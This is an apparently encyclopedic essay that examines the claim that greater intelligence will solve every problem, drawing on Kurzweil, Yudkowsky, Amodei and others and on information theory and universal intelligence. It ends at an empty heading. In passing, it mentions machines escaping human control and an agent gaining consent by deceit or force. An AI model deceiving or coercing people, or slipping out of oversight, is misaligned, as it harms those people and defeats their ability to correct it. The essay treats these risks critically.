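# The singularitarian claim that every problem is a problem of information and that greater intelligence will solve it

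## What the claim says and who has made it

A technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines more intelligent than people make technical change too fast and too deep to foresee. A singularitarian expects such a point, thinks it can be good for people and wants to help bring it about safely. Some singularitarians, and some people who would reject that label, also believe that problems such as illness, poverty, war, bad government and sudden catastrophe persist largely because people know too little or use what they know poorly. They think minds that knew far more and used their knowledge far better would end most of these problems, or at least greatly reduce them.

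Nobody has written a standard defence of this view. It appears in the prologue of a popular book, in magazine articles, in a company slogan and in essays by chief executives. Some versions cover every problem and others only a good many, so an objection can refute the stronger versions without refuting the weaker ones.

### Where the words come from

"Singularity" began as a mathematical term. The function 1/x has a singularity at zero because its value grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero. Astrophysicists adopted the word for the centre of a black hole. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann applied it to history, remarking that ever faster technical progress seemed to approach "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. The inventor Ray Kurzweil traces this history in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) and treats von Neumann's remark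 as the first use of the word for an event in human history.

The statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism in 1965. He argued that a machine that could far outdo the cleverest person at every intellectual activity could also design a machine better than itself. That machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would soon be far behind. Good called this an intelligence explosion and concluded that the first such machine would be the "last invention that man need ever make". Kurzweil uses the sentence as an epigraph but omits the end, where Good adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Good was also writing about inventions, and solving many human problems does not depend on a new invention.

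Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, popularized the term "technological singularity" in a 1983 magazine article and a 1993 paper for a NASA symposium. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, while people can try things out in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Machines that ran such trials faster still would open a gap between themselves and people as wide as the one between people and animals. Vinge expected the old rules to stop applying and progress to run away "beyond any hope of control", and he did not present this as good news.

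By the 2000s the word "singularity" had several meanings, and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky sorted them into three schools: accelerating change, the event horizon and the intelligence explosion. Kurzweil belongs to the first. He forecasts that information technology will keep improving exponentially and bring about a singularity in 2045. Vinge is the usual example of the second, which holds that nobody can predict what will happen after greater minds arrive. Yudkowsky placed his own work in the third, which is Good's, and said that it had little to do with Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of components on a chip). He also complained that the word had picked up "all sorts of unsavory connotations". Singularity University, a Californian teaching organisation, uses the word more loosely, and has offered courses on using fast-improving technologies to solve "global grand challenges".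 Transpolitica's *What is the Singularity?* objects that such courses have little to do with a singularity in any of the older senses.

The meaning of "singularitarian" has also shifted. Mark Potts, who wrote as Mark Plus, coined the word in 1991 among the Extropians, a circle of technological optimists, for anyone who believes in the concept of a singularity. It then came to mean an activist, a "friend of the Singularity". In his Singularitarian Principles of 2000, Yudkowsky described the singularity as a secular, non-mystical event that is possible and good for the world, and a singularitarian as someone who works towards it. In 2005 Kurzweil dropped the requirement to work towards it, and defined a singularitarian as someone who understands the singularity and has thought about what it means for his or her own life. But he shared the philosopher Max More's worry about a "passive Singularitarianism",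 in which people neglect today's problems because they expect future machines to solve them.

### The argument in four premises

Laid out as an argument, the view looks like this.

1. Every problem is a lack of information or of the ability to use it.
2. Intelligence is the general ability to get and use information.
3. Intelligence can be raised far above the human level.
4. Enough intelligence can obtain whatever else a solution needs.

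Conclusion: raising intelligence far enough will solve every problem.

Premises 1 and 2 together imply that every problem is a shortage of intelligence, or of something that intelligence would find. A doctor may lack the information needed to cure a disease, or lack the ability to use it, as when she overlooks a cure already in the journals. Premise 3 is that this shortage can be overcome.

The argument needs premise 4 because hardly anyone believes premise 1 quite literally. If every problem really were a lack of information, there would be nothing else to obtain. But people who know how to make a vaccine may still lack a factory, glass vials, a licence and willing patients. A defender of the argument can grant this and answer that a clever enough agent would get these things too, by designing a cheaper factory, earning the money and persuading the doubters. The argument therefore depends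 heavily on premise 4, which has to cover very different cases. Getting glass is a matter of engineering, but getting consent is harder, since an agent could also make people comply by deceit or force, and most of them would call that a new problem.

The claim also depends on how broadly "intelligence" is defined. The intelligence predicted in premise 3 is usually called superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds people in nearly every field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 1997 definition, which TerminalAwareness, Trenor and Sotala quote in a reference entry on the Alignment Forum, expressly includes "scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills". Under that definition, one cannot object that a superintelligence might be brilliant but foolish, because a foolish machine would not qualify. But anyone who defends premise 3 must then show that wisdom can be increased in the way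 that calculating speed can.

### Strong, middle and weak versions

Few people claim outright that greater intelligence will solve every problem, so it helps to distinguish three versions of the claim. In the strong version, more intelligence is enough to solve every problem. In the middle version, it is the best single way to solve most problems. In the weak version, it helps with many problems.

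The three versions call for different evidence. A single problem that no amount of intelligence could solve would refute the strong version. The middle version allows for such problems if they are few compared with the rest. Unlike the strong version, though, it requires evidence that effort spent on raising intelligence would do more good than the same effort spent on roads, courts, vaccination campaigns and the like. The weak version needs almost no defence. Anyone who has consulted an engineer already accepts it, so it gives nobody a reason to expect or hasten a singularity.

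People who make the claim also differ on how soon they expect results. Someone may think that intelligence will eventually overcome nearly every obstacle and still expect modest results in the first ten years. Two people can therefore quote each other with approval but disagree about what will happen in their lifetimes.

### Kurzweil's general statements and his particular cases

Kurzweil's book is the fullest source for the argument, and its most sweeping sentence is in the prologue. As a boy he read the Tom Swift Jr. novels, in which the hero gets into trouble, retires to a basement laboratory and thinks of a way out. He says he still holds the philosophy he took from them, that whatever the problem, in business, health, love, science or society, "there is an idea that can enable us to prevail". He adds that we can find the idea and then need to implement it.

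Kurzweil is making three separate claims: that a saving idea exists, that people can find it, and that they must then put it into practice. By including the third, he concedes that having the idea is not enough. In the prologue, he supports the first only with the novels and his own career as an inventor. A later chapter has something closer to evidence. When doctors diagnosed him with type 2 diabetes and the standard treatment made it worse, he read the scientific literature, devised his own programme and, by his account, reversed the disease. This is a favourable case, because it shows what information can do for one determined patient who has money and needs nobody's agreement.

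Kurzweil comes closest to premise 1 in the chapter on being a singularitarian, where he writes, "The ideas exist to solve most any problem that we encounter." The exceptions are mostly problems that nobody can yet articulate. For the rest, he thinks the main challenge is to state the problem exactly, in words or sometimes in equations, and the solution will follow. The words "most any" make this weaker than the strong version of the premise. The claim also fits engineering problems better than political ones, since the parties to a political quarrel often cannot agree on what the problem is. Kurzweil writes that the world is "awash in information" and that the work of intelligence is to pick out the few patterns that matter and discard the rest. In the terms of premise 1, he thinks people mostly lack the ability to use the information they already have.

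Another of his phrases sounds like the premise and is about something else. In a passage on work he looks ahead to a time "once essentially everything of value is composed of information". The subject there is the cost of goods. He expects molecular manufacturing, in which tiny machines would assemble products from cheap raw materials, to bring the cost of any object down to pennies per pound plus the cost of the design. By the late 2020s, on his forecast, the value of food, clothes and energy would lie almost entirely in their information. The forecast depends on a technology that nobody has yet built. Even if it came true, it would be a fact about prices, and a problem is not a product. (He describes biology in similar terms, with the genome as software.)

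He also doesn't expect a world made of information to be peaceful. In his passage on work, he warns of a "profound struggle" over who may copy what. In his pages on warfare, once everything is information, victory goes to the side that controls its own information and disrupts the enemy's. Both sides in such a war have plenty of intelligence, but they want incompatible things, and more intelligence gives them better weapons.

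Kurzweil states premise 4 most boldly in the chapter on genetics, nanotechnology and robotics. He calls intelligence the most powerful force in the universe and says that, when sufficiently advanced, it is "smart enough to anticipate and overcome any obstacles that stand in its path". He qualifies this in the next paragraph, where he writes that each of the three revolutions will solve the problems left by earlier ones and bring new perils. Genetics will overcome disease but make engineered viruses possible. Nanotechnology will protect people from those viruses but create self-replicating machines that are more dangerous still. Advanced AI will guard against those machines, but he then asks what will protect people from a "pathological intelligence that exceeds our own". He says he has a strategy for dealing with this, which is a weaker claim than that intelligence will overcome any obstacle.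 He also concedes that matter saturated with intelligence would still obey physical law. He would bet on a way round the speed of light, but he labels the bet speculation.

He claims less again when he discusses specific problems. According to the book's jacket, "world hunger and poverty will be solved", but in the text he expects the underclass to "largely disappear" over two to three decades because of the wealth that the new technologies create. His argument about recessions is in effect about information. Firms overinvest and overstock, he says, and faster information and more transparent markets have softened the resulting slumps, though he does not expect the cycle to vanish at once. The worst financial crisis since the 1930s occurred three years after the book came out, in well-connected markets full of intelligent people, so the softening was at best incomplete.

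AIDS drugs at first worked poorly and cost more than ten thousand dollars per patient a year. By 2005 they worked much better and cost several hundred dollars a year in poor countries, which Kurzweil credits to the general tendency of technologies to become cheap. He also calls it tragic that rich countries did not do more to share the drugs while millions died. By his own account, then, the knowledge to treat these patients existed for some years while rich countries were unwilling to pay for their medicine.

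So the book's general sentences state the strong version of the claim, or differ from it by a word or two, and its worked examples support the middle version. He describes the singularity as neither utopian nor dystopian. He says it will let people overcome age-old problems and will equally amplify their power to act on destructive impulses.

### The Singularity Institute and its conditions

Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in 2000. The institute's definition was narrower than Kurzweil's. *What is the Singularity?* (2010) defines the singularity as "the technological creation of smarter-than-human intelligence", whether by AI, direct links between brains and computers, genetic engineering, or scanning a brain and running a copy of it. An earlier statement, which Nova (2004), in *[Prospective] The Singularity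 Institute* reproduced on a blog, explains the name by analogy with a black hole. Our model of the future, on this account, breaks down once the future contains minds smarter than ours, much as physics breaks down at a black hole's centre.

The comparison to an event horizon is hard to reconcile with any confident promise. If nobody can model a future with greater minds in it, nobody can model the end of poverty in that future either. Kurzweil sees the difficulty and replies that looking past the horizon is hard for him but not impossible. Anyone else who accepts the comparison and also predicts the end of disease and war similarly needs to explain how they can foresee part of that future.

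Yudkowsky was at first eager to speed up the singularity. Within about eight months he had begun to doubt that high intelligence would bring benevolence, and he turned to the question of how to build AI that would be friendly to people. His later reasoning starts from a thought experiment about Gandhi. If Gandhi were offered a pill that would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it, because he doesn't want anyone killed. Yudkowsky concludes that minds able to rewrite themselves will tend to keep their original motives, so the goals of the first such mind may determine the future. He has called the human brain "some of the most powerful stuff in the known universe", but this doesn't imply that its power will be used well.

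The four premises cover only what intelligence can do, but solving a problem also requires that whoever commands the intelligence wants it solved. The Singularity Institute built its public aims around this second requirement. In 2011 it gave its mission as ensuring that smarter-than-human intelligence "benefits society", a goal that would be unnecessary if the benefit came automatically. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues say the institute's purpose is to reduce the risk that an intelligence explosion ends in catastrophe. People who hold this view accept premise 3 and much of premise 4, but deny that intelligence is enough.

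An advocate can also hold the middle version explicitly. GOOD's article *Why the Fuss About Intelligence* lists involuntary death, disease, poverty, inequality, war and environmental damage as problems that smarter beings could solve. It then concedes that such an intelligence "might not be able to solve all of them" and predicts only that it would do much better than people do. The article still forecasts large effects, including a cure for all human diseases and the capture of the sun's entire energy output. "Middle" describes how much the writer claims for intelligence as a means, not the size of the predicted effects.

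### Hassabis, Altman and Amodei

The shortest version of the claim comes from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. For years he described the company's plan as having two steps: solve intelligence, and then use it to solve everything else. Taken literally, this slogan is the strong version of the claim. But when Hassabis explains it, he talks mainly about science, with AI as the ultimate tool for speeding up discovery. "Everything else" then means something closer to diseases, materials and physics than to border disputes or loneliness, so it would be unfair to attribute a theory of politics to him based on the slogan alone.

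Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has come closer to writing the argument down. In *The Intelligence Age* (September 2024), he forecast that repairing the climate, founding a space colony and discovering all of physics would eventually become commonplace. In *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), he argues more carefully that ideas and the means of carrying them out have long been the two limits on human progress, and that if people had abundant intelligence and energy, along with good governance, they could in theory have anything else. This claim is as broad as the strong version, but two of its three conditions are not intelligence. Energy might come under premise 4, since clever machines could design better power stations. Good governance is harder to fit in, because people who hope that intelligence will repair politics expect it to be a result, while Altman treats it as a precondition.

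Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, rejects the strong version of the claim. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he asks what would follow from a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, each working at ten to a hundred times human speed. He uses the label "the Singularity" for the view that such machines would transform the world in seconds or days by solving every scientific and practical task almost at once. He finds this implausible because of limits such as the time experiments take, and writes that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust". He finds it just as implausible that real-world data and social obstacles already hold back progress so firmly that greater intelligence would add very little.

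The change he expects in between is still very large. He thinks a big supply of talented, creative researchers could raise the rate of major discoveries in biology tenfold or more. He also thinks intelligence will increasingly find ways around the other limits, although some, especially physical laws, will always remain. This is the middle version of the claim with a timetable, and he argues for it case by case in science. He is much less sure about politics. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, his January 2026 essay on the dangers, Amodei repeats his definition of powerful AI word for word. Yet, as Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him, he finds it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems have the maturity to wield such power. This suggests he doesn't expect the machines to supply that maturity.

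Some readers think he concedes too much. One commenter on the forum LessWrong, in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, asks how anyone could be confident that there is no way to speed up or get around most of the bottlenecks on his list. The question is fair, because people have often mistaken the limits of their own ingenuity for limits of nature. But it does not establish the strong version, because uncertainty about whether an obstacle is permanent does not show that it will be overcome. The commenter also allows that there may be some hard limits.

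### Whether critics have a real target

None of these writers sets out all four premises and applies them to politics, economics, rare catastrophes and human needs together, so the argument in that form is a reconstruction. Kurzweil comes closest. He discusses growth, poverty, illness, war, schooling and death, and his book contains at least something similar to each premise. However, his treatment of politics is thin. Two months after the book was published, he gave a talk to foreign-policy specialists, the Council on Foreign Relations' *An Exponentially Expanding Future From Exponentially Shrinking Technology*, and opened by observing that commerce, dialogue and political processes increasingly cross national borders. This is true, but it does not show that a border dispute is a lack of information. Black swans, Nassim Taleb's term for rare events of great effect that past experience did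 not lead people to expect, became a common topic only with Taleb's 2007 book. Kurzweil's chapter on dangers deals with ones he can already name.

A reconstruction of the claim can mistakenly attribute one author's boldest statement to another. The science journalist John Horgan, a sharp critic of the singularity, made this kind of mistake publicly when he interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 on the assumption that he was a disciple of Kurzweil. The conversation went badly. Horgan admits the error in the introduction to a later interview, Scientific American's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, and calls Yudkowsky "no one's follower". Kurzweil and Yudkowsky differ on the points that matter here. Kurzweil bases his hopes on trends in information technology, while Yudkowsky sets those trends aside and worries about what goals the first self-improving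 mind will have.

Influential people have, however, made the strong version of the claim that critics attack. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, wrote an admiring blurb for Kurzweil's book and later coined "thinkism" for the belief that problems can be solved by thinking about them hard enough. The label could apply to Kurzweil's line about overcoming any obstacle, and to Hassabis's two-step plan if one takes it literally. But an objection to the strong version does not refute most of what Amodei, Altman and the institute's researchers have written, because they had already conceded that something besides intelligence is needed. To rebut them, a critic has to show how much else is needed and that more intelligence would not readily supply it.

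## What it means for a problem to consist of information

Premise 1 is that every problem is a lack of information or of the ability to use it. "Information" has several established meanings. The premise is plainly false under one, true of almost anything a person could write down under another, and worth arguing about only under a third.

### Shannon, algorithmic and meaningful information

In the 1940s Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, wanted to measure how much a communication line carries. His measure depends only on how probable the possible messages are. If message i has probability pᵢ, the average information per message, in bits, is

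H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

A fair coin toss carries one bit of information, while a toss of a two-headed coin carries none because everyone knows the result beforehand. In *Descartes before the horse*, the philosopher Wilkins (2011) describes this measure as the number of binary decisions needed to get from a field of possible states to a single one. He adds that Shannon was fairly clear that it had nothing to do with meaning. For example, "the tumour is benign" and "the parcel has arrived" carry the same number of bits if each was as likely to be true as false.

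In Shannon's sense of information, premise 1 would mean that every problem is uncertainty about which of several possibilities is the real one. That is false, because someone can be certain that there is no food in the house and still be hungry.

Algorithmic information is the length of the shortest program that makes a standard computer print a given string of symbols and then stop. Kurzweil takes this definition from the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. A thousand-bit pattern repeated a thousand times fills a million bits, but little more than a thousand bits can specify it. Ordinary compression software cannot shorten the first million bits of pi, yet a short program generates them. Since there may always be a shorter, undiscovered program, compressing a file gives only an upper limit on its algorithmic information. By this measure, a long record of coin tosses contains more information than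 a textbook of the same length, because nobody can compress the tosses.

On this reading, premise 1 would mean that people lack a particular string of symbols. That is true of any missing solution that could be written down, such as the recipe for a vaccine or the text of a treaty, but having the string may not help. A short program can define perfect chess by searching every possible game to its end, but no computer could finish the search. Someone who has that program has all the algorithmic information about perfect chess and still doesn't know the best opening move. They lack computing power, which premise 1 has to count as part of "the ability to use it".

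Kurzweil sees that a count of bits is not enough. He estimates that the atoms in a kilogram of rock could hold about 10²⁷ bits, far more than the human genetic code. A phone book is full of data that hardly compresses. He therefore introduces the idea of order, which he defines as "information that fits a purpose". A commenter makes a similar point under *Information theory and FOOM*, a LessWrong post that treats information as power to solve problems ("FOOM" is the forum's slang for a sudden explosion of machine intelligence). The commenter says that chopping up a working program and rearranging the pieces will probably produce something useless, though it has as many bits as before. Information that helps with a problem has to be about something and bear on what somebody is trying to do.

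This is meaningful information, which premise 1 requires, but it involves purposes that a count of bits leaves out. Kurzweil says that order requires a measure of success suited to each situation, and that the programmer has to provide this measure when engineers use simulated evolution to design a jet engine. Engineers can usually agree on what makes a jet engine good, but two villages that want the same river may not agree on what would count as a solution. Knowing everything each village wants would not settle who should get the water, even though, as a defender of premise 1 can point out, people's wishes are facts too and one can find them out by asking.

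### Whether the world consists of information

Premise 1 could be false even if the world consists of information, or if information can describe everything in the world. Both theses are easy to confuse with it.

The physicist John Wheeler summed up the idea that the world consists of information as "it from bit". He held that physical things owe their existence to the yes-or-no answers observers get by measuring nature. In Wilkins's less charitable reconstruction, physicists can clearly describe any state of the universe, a clear description has an information content, and therefore the universe is made from information. That conclusion doesn't follow from those premises, but Wilkins leaves out Wheeler's reasons from quantum measurement, where the choice of what to measure affects what an observer can find.

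Kurzweil reports a related view from the computer scientist Edward Fredkin, who believes that the universe is literally a computer. Fredkin showed that, in principle, there is no lower limit to the energy needed to process information. Kurzweil infers that we can regard information as more fundamental than matter and energy. This conclusion goes well beyond Fredkin's result, since a computer that used almost no energy would still have to be made of something.

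Another argument for the same conclusion comes from the physics of heat. The philosopher of science Norton (2026) argues against it in *Claims that information is fundamental are mistaken*. His introduction reports that Demis Hassabis recently raised the possibility that information is at least as basic as mass or energy. Norton starts with a formula that appears in both physics and information theory. Entropy governs which heat processes can happen. Physicists calculate it for a body at a steady temperature by adding up −k pᵢ log pᵢ over the body's possible states, where pᵢ is the probability of each state and k is Boltzmann's constant. Apart from the k, this is Shannon's formula. Norton replies that the formula only measures how spread out a set of probabilities is, much like an average or a variance, and that nobody infers a deep connection between two subjects because both use averages.

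He also argues that the probabilities mean different things. A single gas molecule in a warm box keeps moving, and the probability of each state reflects how often the molecule is in it. If a partition is added so the box can serve as a memory, with the molecule on the left for 0 and on the right for 1, the molecule has to stay on its side for the memory to work. A probability of one half for each side then expresses only ignorance about where the molecule is.

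Much of the case for a deeper link concerns Maxwell's demon, an imaginary being that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so makes entropy fall, which the second law of thermodynamics forbids. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed that the demon fails because learning one bit creates at least k log 2 of entropy. Followers of Rolf Landauer say that the entropy is created later, when the demon erases its memory. Norton points out that these accounts conflict and that some demons need no information at all. One is a trapdoor on a light spring that only fast molecules can push open. It fails because the door's own heat makes it flap, letting molecules through both ways. By Liouville's theorem in mechanics, the total volume of states open to a closed system never shrinks, and Norton thinks this is enough to rule out every demon. He also calculates that driving just one step of such a device to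 completion against random fluctuations, at odds of 20 to 1, creates about 3k of entropy, compared with only about 0.7k for the bit in dispute.

The best reply also uses Liouville's theorem. Erasing a memory sets it to 0 whatever it held before, so two possible starting states become one. If the total volume of states cannot shrink, the surroundings have to make up the difference by gaining heat. On this view, the heat Landauer describes is a consequence of the theorem. Norton's distinction between the two kinds of probability suggests he would answer that a memory holding a 0 is in only one of the two states. The other exists only in the mind of someone who doesn't know what the memory holds, so nothing physical has to shrink. Even if Norton is right, he has removed only one support for the view that information is fundamental, because Wheeler's reasons from quantum measurement do not depend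 on thermodynamics.

Premise 1 hardly depends on who is right. Suppose Wheeler is right and the world consists of bits. Then drought and rain are both patterns of bits. A farmer with dry fields lacks the bits that make up rain. She may already know everything about the drought, but she would still have to change the weather to end it. Wheeler uses "information" to mean what things consist of, while premise 1 is about what people know. If Fredkin is right, people might even be unable to know some things in advance, because he thinks that letting a process run is often the fastest way to learn what it will do. Kurzweil agrees that there is usually no shortcut.

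### Describing a thing and having it

Many people who reject Wheeler's thesis would accept the more modest one that information can describe everything. Wilkins thinks this modest thesis tempts people to mistake a description for the thing described. He notes that a computer model of the solar system does not weigh as much as the solar system. One of his readers suggests that Kurzweil makes this mistake.

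Another reader makes the better point that, although a simulated storm doesn't soak the computer, a simulated brain that received the same signals as a real one might still think, because the process is what interests us in a brain. Wilkins replies that people choose which processes interest them, and that something they leave out as mere material may turn out to be essential.

The reader's point holds for many problems. For someone who wants a proof, a translation or a piece of software, a complete description of the solution is the solution. But a complete description of a bridge or a kidney is only a set of instructions, and somebody still has to find the steel or the donor. Experiences are a disputed case, which the philosopher Robert Nozick explored with his imaginary experience machine. Premise 1 is most convincing for proofs and software, which may be part of its appeal to people who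 work on them.

In *One Half a Manifesto*, the virtual-reality pioneer Jaron Lanier (2000) attacks a broader form of the same way of thinking. The first of the six beliefs he calls "cybernetic totalism" is that patterns of information provide the ultimate and best way to understand reality. Lanier accepts that one can look at things this way, but objects that his colleagues "confuse the viability of a perspective with its triumphant superiority". He recalls that in the early days of computer graphics, it felt as though programmers had created all possible images at once, since every image was a rearrangement of bits they controlled. He thinks that people who see culture in the same way stop paying attention to the particulars of any time and place.

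Lanier gives two arguments against the belief. First, real computers break down for reasons that people cannot always analyse, so the pure information systems of theory do not correctly describe even computers. Second, a computer is a computer only within a culture, and he doubts that Martians could tell a Macintosh from a space heater.

Kurzweil (2001), in *One Half of an Argument*, rejects the label "cybernetic totalist". He answers the complaint that machines are unreliable with examples of complex software that seldom fails, such as programs that land aircraft and monitor patients in critical care. One can add that a model may be the best available even though nothing fits it exactly. Astronomers, for example, predict the movements of planets very well by treating them as points with mass but no size.

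The Martians could experiment, and they would find that pressing the keys changes the screen in regular and complicated ways, while nothing similar happens with a space heater. They could therefore discover that the machine computes, but not, from the machine alone, that one of its files was a tax return or that a wrong figure in it would get somebody into trouble. So Lanier seems to be wrong about computation but right about meaning, and premise 1 depends on meaning. He says these disputes depend partly on technical arguments and partly on taste and faith.

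### Kurzweil's count of the genome

Kurzweil's best-known use of information as a measure shows how much a count of bits can leave out. He estimates the complexity of the human brain's design from the genome, which has about 3 billion base pairs. Each pair is one of four kinds and takes 2 bits to record, so the total is 6 billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which he rounds to 800 million. Much of this is repetition, including one sequence that occurs hundreds of thousands of times. He cites work suggesting that lossless compression can remove 90 per cent, which leaves about 80 million bytes.

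Kurzweil checks the figure in another way. About 26,000 genes with 3,000 useful bases each make 78 million bases, or roughly 20 million bytes. Genes encode proteins in groups of three bases. There are 64 possible groups but only 21 meanings, so a more efficient code would need about 15 million bytes, and ordinary compression would bring that below 12 million. He then assumes that the DNA that controls the genes contains about as much again, for a total of 24 million. This last step is a guess, and he says that researchers are still in the early stages of learning what that DNA does.

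He put the total at 23 million bytes in 2001, at 30 to 100 million in 2005, and at about 50 million in a later blog post quoted in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*. All are modest by the standards of commercial software. In the blog post he argues that the brain looks at least 100 million times more complicated than it really is, "because the design is in the genome". He puts the information in an adult brain at about 10¹⁸ bits, and thinks that whatever isn't in the genome comes from partly random growth and from experience.

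The biologist PZ Myers (2010) disagrees in *Kurzweil still doesn't understand the brain*. He describes the genome as a seed that starts a process in which many later activities and interactions add more and more information. A living cell has to read the DNA, the resulting proteins fold according to the laws of chemistry, cells signal to their neighbours, and all of this happens in a womb. Kurzweil's total leaves most of this out, and such omissions can be very large. For example, if a builder already has complete plans for two cathedrals, a client can order one with a single bit, but counting only that bit leaves out all the information in the plans.

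There is a theorem about this. Write K_U(x) for the length of the shortest program that produces x on computer U, and K_V(x) for the same thing on computer V. If both are universal, meaning that each can run any program given suitable instructions, then there is a constant c such that, for every x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

The constant depends on the two machines but not on x. A program can make U imitate V, and any program for V will run on U with this imitator attached. The shortest program for x on U is therefore longer than the shortest on V by at most the length of the imitator, and the same holds with the machines swapped.

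Mathematicians often ignore a fixed constant because it makes little difference for extremely long strings, but for a particular string of 50 million bytes it could be larger than everything else in the calculation. A cell is not a universal computer, so the theorem applies to the genome only by analogy, but the analogy is close enough to show the problem with Kurzweil's estimate. He has measured the length of a program written for a cell. To get the length of a program for an ordinary computer, he needs to add the length of the code that would make the computer do what a cell does, and nobody knows how long that code would be.

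In his book, Kurzweil grants that the count should also include the chemical markers that control the genes and the machinery that builds proteins, but says that they do not significantly change the order of magnitude. This is partly convincing, since the genome already includes the genes for that machinery. However, it does not account for the laws of chemistry. Those laws may be short to write down, but a computer that used them to grow a brain atom by atom would need an enormous amount of time, as with the program for perfect chess. A faster method would need short cuts, which would make the program longer. In a later answer, which Myers quotes, Kurzweil says that he never proposed to reverse-engineer the brain from the genome, and that he was only arguing against people who thought it would take trillions of lines of code. His estimate is a reasonable argument that inherited DNA contains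 less design than the finished brain suggests, but it does not set a secure limit on the length of a brain program.

Counting bits also does not show which ones matter. A participant in the discussion of *Information theory and FOOM* remarks that changing one bit in a genome can often kill the organism. To a doctor, that one bit could matter more than millions of others.

### What would be left if everyone knew everything relevant

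One way to test premise 1 on an actual problem is to ask: if everyone concerned knew everything relevant, what trouble would be left? Call this the full-information test. Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, has a formula that makes part of it exact. Let s stand for the possible states of the world, p(s) for their probabilities, a for the available actions and u(a, s) for how good the result is. The value of perfect information is

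Σₛ p(s) · maxₐ u(a, s) − maxₐ Σₛ p(s) · u(a, s)

The part before the minus sign is the average result for someone who learns the state first and then picks the best action for it. The part after it is the average result for someone who has to choose one action without knowing the state.

Suppose that a farmer must sow either wheat or millet, and that rain and drought are equally likely.

| Crop | Yield in rain | Yield in drought | Average |
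|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Millet | 60 | 40 | 50 |

Without a forecast she can expect 50 from either crop. With a perfect forecast she sows wheat before rain and gets 100, and sows millet before drought and gets 40. Her average is then 70, so the forecast is worth 20. A forecast that is right three times out of four gives her an average of 60, so it is worth 10.

If it rained every year, the farmer would harvest 100. Without a forecast, she falls short of that by 50 on average, and perfect information removes 20 of the shortfall. The other 30 is due to lack of rain, because in half of all years even a perfectly informed farmer harvests 40 instead of 100.

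A defender of premise 1 can fairly object that the example fixes the farmer's options in advance. The farmer may know the weather and still lack relevant information, because somebody else might know how to grow wheat in a drought. Suppose an engineer shows her how to irrigate, irrigated wheat yields 100 in any weather, and irrigating costs the equivalent of 15 each season she does it. Without a forecast, she irrigates every year and averages 85; with one, she irrigates only before droughts and averages 92.5. Irrigation removes 35 of the original shortfall of 50, and the forecast removes another 7.5. The remaining 7.5 is the cost of irrigating in dry years, averaged over all years.

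This result is much better for premise 1, and it shows how much the answer depends on what "everything relevant" includes. Knowing only the facts about a situation often leaves a good deal of the problem unsolved. Adding every technique that anyone could ever discover may leave much less unsolved, but nobody can say how much until the discoveries are made. The test also assumes that knowledge can reach the people who need it. The economist Friedrich Hayek doubted this for a whole economy, where knowledge is dispersed among millions of people.

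The 35 also depends on more than information, since the technique works only with a pump, fuel and a supply of water. Economists call knowledge and these inputs complements, because each makes the other more useful and a shortage of one limits what the other can do. The engineer's knowledge is worth 35 to a farmer who has water within reach and can pay for the pump. A neighbour with the same knowledge but no water still averages 50, or 70 with a perfect forecast.

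## Whether intelligence is one thing that can be raised

Premise 2 treats intelligence as one general ability, and premise 3 requires that this ability can rise far above the human level. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which is some reason to speak of one ability in people. Machines do not follow this pattern. A pocket calculator beats every mathematician at arithmetic and can do nothing else. A defender of the argument therefore needs a definition of general intelligence that doesn't depend on how abilities correlate in humans.

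### Average success over computable environments

The most ambitious definition comes from two computer scientists. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, start from the informal idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many different environments. They picture an agent and an environment taking turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, someone tosses two coins, and the player wins them by guessing how many will land heads. An environment can give rewards for anything, including winning at chess or finding food, so this format covers nearly any task. The score of an agent π is

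Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every computer-simulable environment μ whose total reward cannot exceed 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, and each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment with a 20-bit description therefore counts about a thousandth as much as one with a 10-bit description.

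The weights favor agents that prefer simple explanations. Most people would continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, but a fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next. Legg and Hutter think it is intelligent to choose the simpler rule, and doing so works better on average across all their environments.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, gets a very low score because it succeeds in one fairly complicated environment and fails in the rest. A simple program that only keeps a table of which actions led to which rewards would do better. AIXI, an imaginary agent, gets the highest possible score. It considers every computable environment consistent with what it has observed, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward. No computer can run AIXI, because no program can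 compute K in every case.

This gives "general" a precise meaning, but the scores depend on an arbitrary choice of computer. As with Kurzweil's count of the genome, switching to another computer can change K by up to a constant. Here K is an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of about 10³⁰. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that an unlucky choice of computer can make AIXI misbehave drastically, and they call the measure "entirely subjective". Legg and Hutter had expected the choice between simple computers to matter little for highly intelligent agents, though they admitted that nobody had found an elegant solution. The formula therefore cannot settle whether one agent is more intelligent than another when they are good at different things.

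### What the no-free-lunch theorems rule out

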